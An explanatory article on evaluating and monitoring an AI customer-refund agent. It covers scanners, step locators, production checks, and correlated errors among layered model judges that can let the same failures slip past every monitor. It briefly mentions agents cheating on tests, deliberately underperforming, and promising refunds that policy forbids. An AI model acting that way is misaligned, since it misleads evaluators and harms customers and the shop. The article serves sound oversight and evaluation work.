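The refund pipeline uses narrow diagnostic tools at three points. One is before the shop trusts a score, when scanners look for refusals, broken tools and cheating. The findings can reveal problems with the test as well as the agent. A crashed container, for example, isn't evidence of how good version 1.5 is, but it means the shop can't take the score at face value.

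After a failure, a step locator of the kind tested on TRAIL helps to find the faulty step, and a scanner finds other runs with the same fault. Running the locator on every successful refund is of little use, because it will report some harmless mistakes and false alarms, most of which nobody will have a reason to act on.

In production, a check is worth running on every conversation if one rare event, such as paying the wrong person, would do serious harm. Code can compare the account with the order before the money leaves and block a payment that doesn't match. Some events can only be recognised by a model, such as an agent promising a refund the policy forbids. The shop can run a model judge afterwards to detect these and alert a person. Langfuse added alerts tied to individual evaluators in September 2026.

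It is tempting to combine all these results into one quality score, and dashboards make it easy. Here is what can happen:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refund handled correctly | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Explanation clear | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Tone polite | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| No refusal | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| No payment to the wrong person | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Average | 93.6% | 93.6% |

When measures are combined into one score, a one-point improvement in tone can hide a tenfold rise in payments to the wrong person, such as from 100 to 1,000 in 100,000 refunds. Weights would help, but no fixed weight suits a measure whose importance depends on what went wrong in each case. The measures also have different error rates and may cover different runs, since a step locator is used mainly on failures. It is better to set a separate limit for each serious fault and hold back any release that exceeds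 one.

A scan that flags nothing doesn't rule out the fault. If a scanner with 80% recall checks 2,000 conversations and flags none, up to 3 / (2,000 × 0.80) = 0.19% of conversations could still contain the fault, at 95% confidence. For an agent with 100,000 runs a day, that is up to about 190 cases a day. The calculation assumes that future conversations resemble the ones scanned and that the recall figure still holds. It doesn't cover faults the scanner wasn't looking for, or faults that left no evidence in the transcript.

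### Do layers of checks catch each other's misses?

Anthropic compares a good evaluation system to the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which each layer misses some failures but another layer catches them. This works only if the layers miss different failures. Several of the refund pipeline's layers may use the same language model as a judge, so they could miss the same ones.

Research on panels of judges gives an idea of how much this matters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the average correlation between the judges' errors, *r*:

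effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. In two other sets of items, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

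A panel can still help someone who doesn't know in advance which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main set, so the panel was clearly better than a judge picked at random. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling e-commerce data, found that a panel of 21 judge configurations beat each of its individual members. By the same formula, though, the 21 were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, because their errors were correlated (0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different ones).

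Those two correlations show what a second layer might add to the refund pipeline. Let each layer miss 20% of false refund claims. The share that both miss is m² + r × m × (1 − m), where *m* is 0.20:

| Second layer | Missed by both, out of 1,000 false claims |
|---|---|
| Makes unrelated mistakes (r = 0) | 40 |
| Judge from another model family (r = 0.34) | 94 |
| Judge from the same family (r = 0.53) | 125 |
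| Makes exactly the same mistakes (r = 1) | 200 |

The correlations come from a different task, so these are only illustrations. They suggest that changing the model family helps somewhat, but a different kind of check, such as the code that reads the refunds table, could help much more.

A judge with a different design is not necessarily independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied a model called Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Ordinary language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% if the mistakes had been independent. Letting Jev handle the easy cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model often saved more than half the cost, but with the cheaper language models it never gained more than 2.7 points over the best single judge. Using the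 vendors' stronger models didn't solve the problem.

The judge may also make the same mistakes as the agent, and so mark wrong answers as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In their data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Errors were also more similar among more accurate models, so a more accurate judge may not be more independent of the agent.

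Layers can fail together even when they use different models. If the trace leaves out the refund tool's reply, no judge that reads the trace can check the agent's claim about the refund. If the rubric allows refunds for 30 days but the policy allows them for 14, every judge that follows the rubric will pass the same improper refunds.

The shop can measure the overlap on its own agent by using failures it found some other way, such as through complaints or the refunds table. Of 200 such failures, the judge and the scanner might each miss 40. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about eight of the same failures. If both actually miss 25 of the same failures, the scanner catches only 15 of the judge's 40 misses, and the shop may decide that the scanner isn't worth its cost.

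Anthropic's claim therefore holds best for the broad mix of methods the company recommends, in which automated tests, live monitoring, user feedback and human review draw on different evidence. The claim is weak when the layers are all model judges. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) treats as an open question whether the protective layers around an agent fail independently enough to give real assurance.

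### Which tools each user needs

A small product team with the refund agent should start with code that compares claimed refunds with the refunds table. It also needs tracing through OpenTelemetry, one platform such as Langfuse or LangSmith, and a few dozen regression tests based on real failures. One person could read a day's 50 conversations in two and a half hours, at three minutes each, so the team doesn't need a carefully validated judge yet. It can probably do without a step locator while its traces are short. A team whose coding agent takes hundreds of steps would need one much sooner.

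Benchmark authors, who have no customers to monitor, need Inspect or Harbor and a reference solution for every task. They also need transcripts from several agents, which they can search with Scout or Docent to find faulty tasks. If the work is too open-ended for code to grade, they need a rubric and enough human labels to measure the judge's accuracy. They should publish results for every task as well as the average, because others need the per-task results to make paired comparisons.

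A government evaluator has to defend its conclusions about models that other organisations built. Inspect's containers and Scout's scanners suit this work. The scanners can check for refusals, cheating and deliberate underperformance, and token limits should be high enough not to hide what a model can do. The evaluator should avoid relying on a judge from the company whose model it is testing. Judges from other companies share many of the same errors, so people should confirm any finding that would change the conclusion and read some of the transcripts in which the scanners found nothing. To learn how often a behaviour occurs in real use, the evaluator would need live traces from the developer, with enough detail about tool results and permissions to interpret them.
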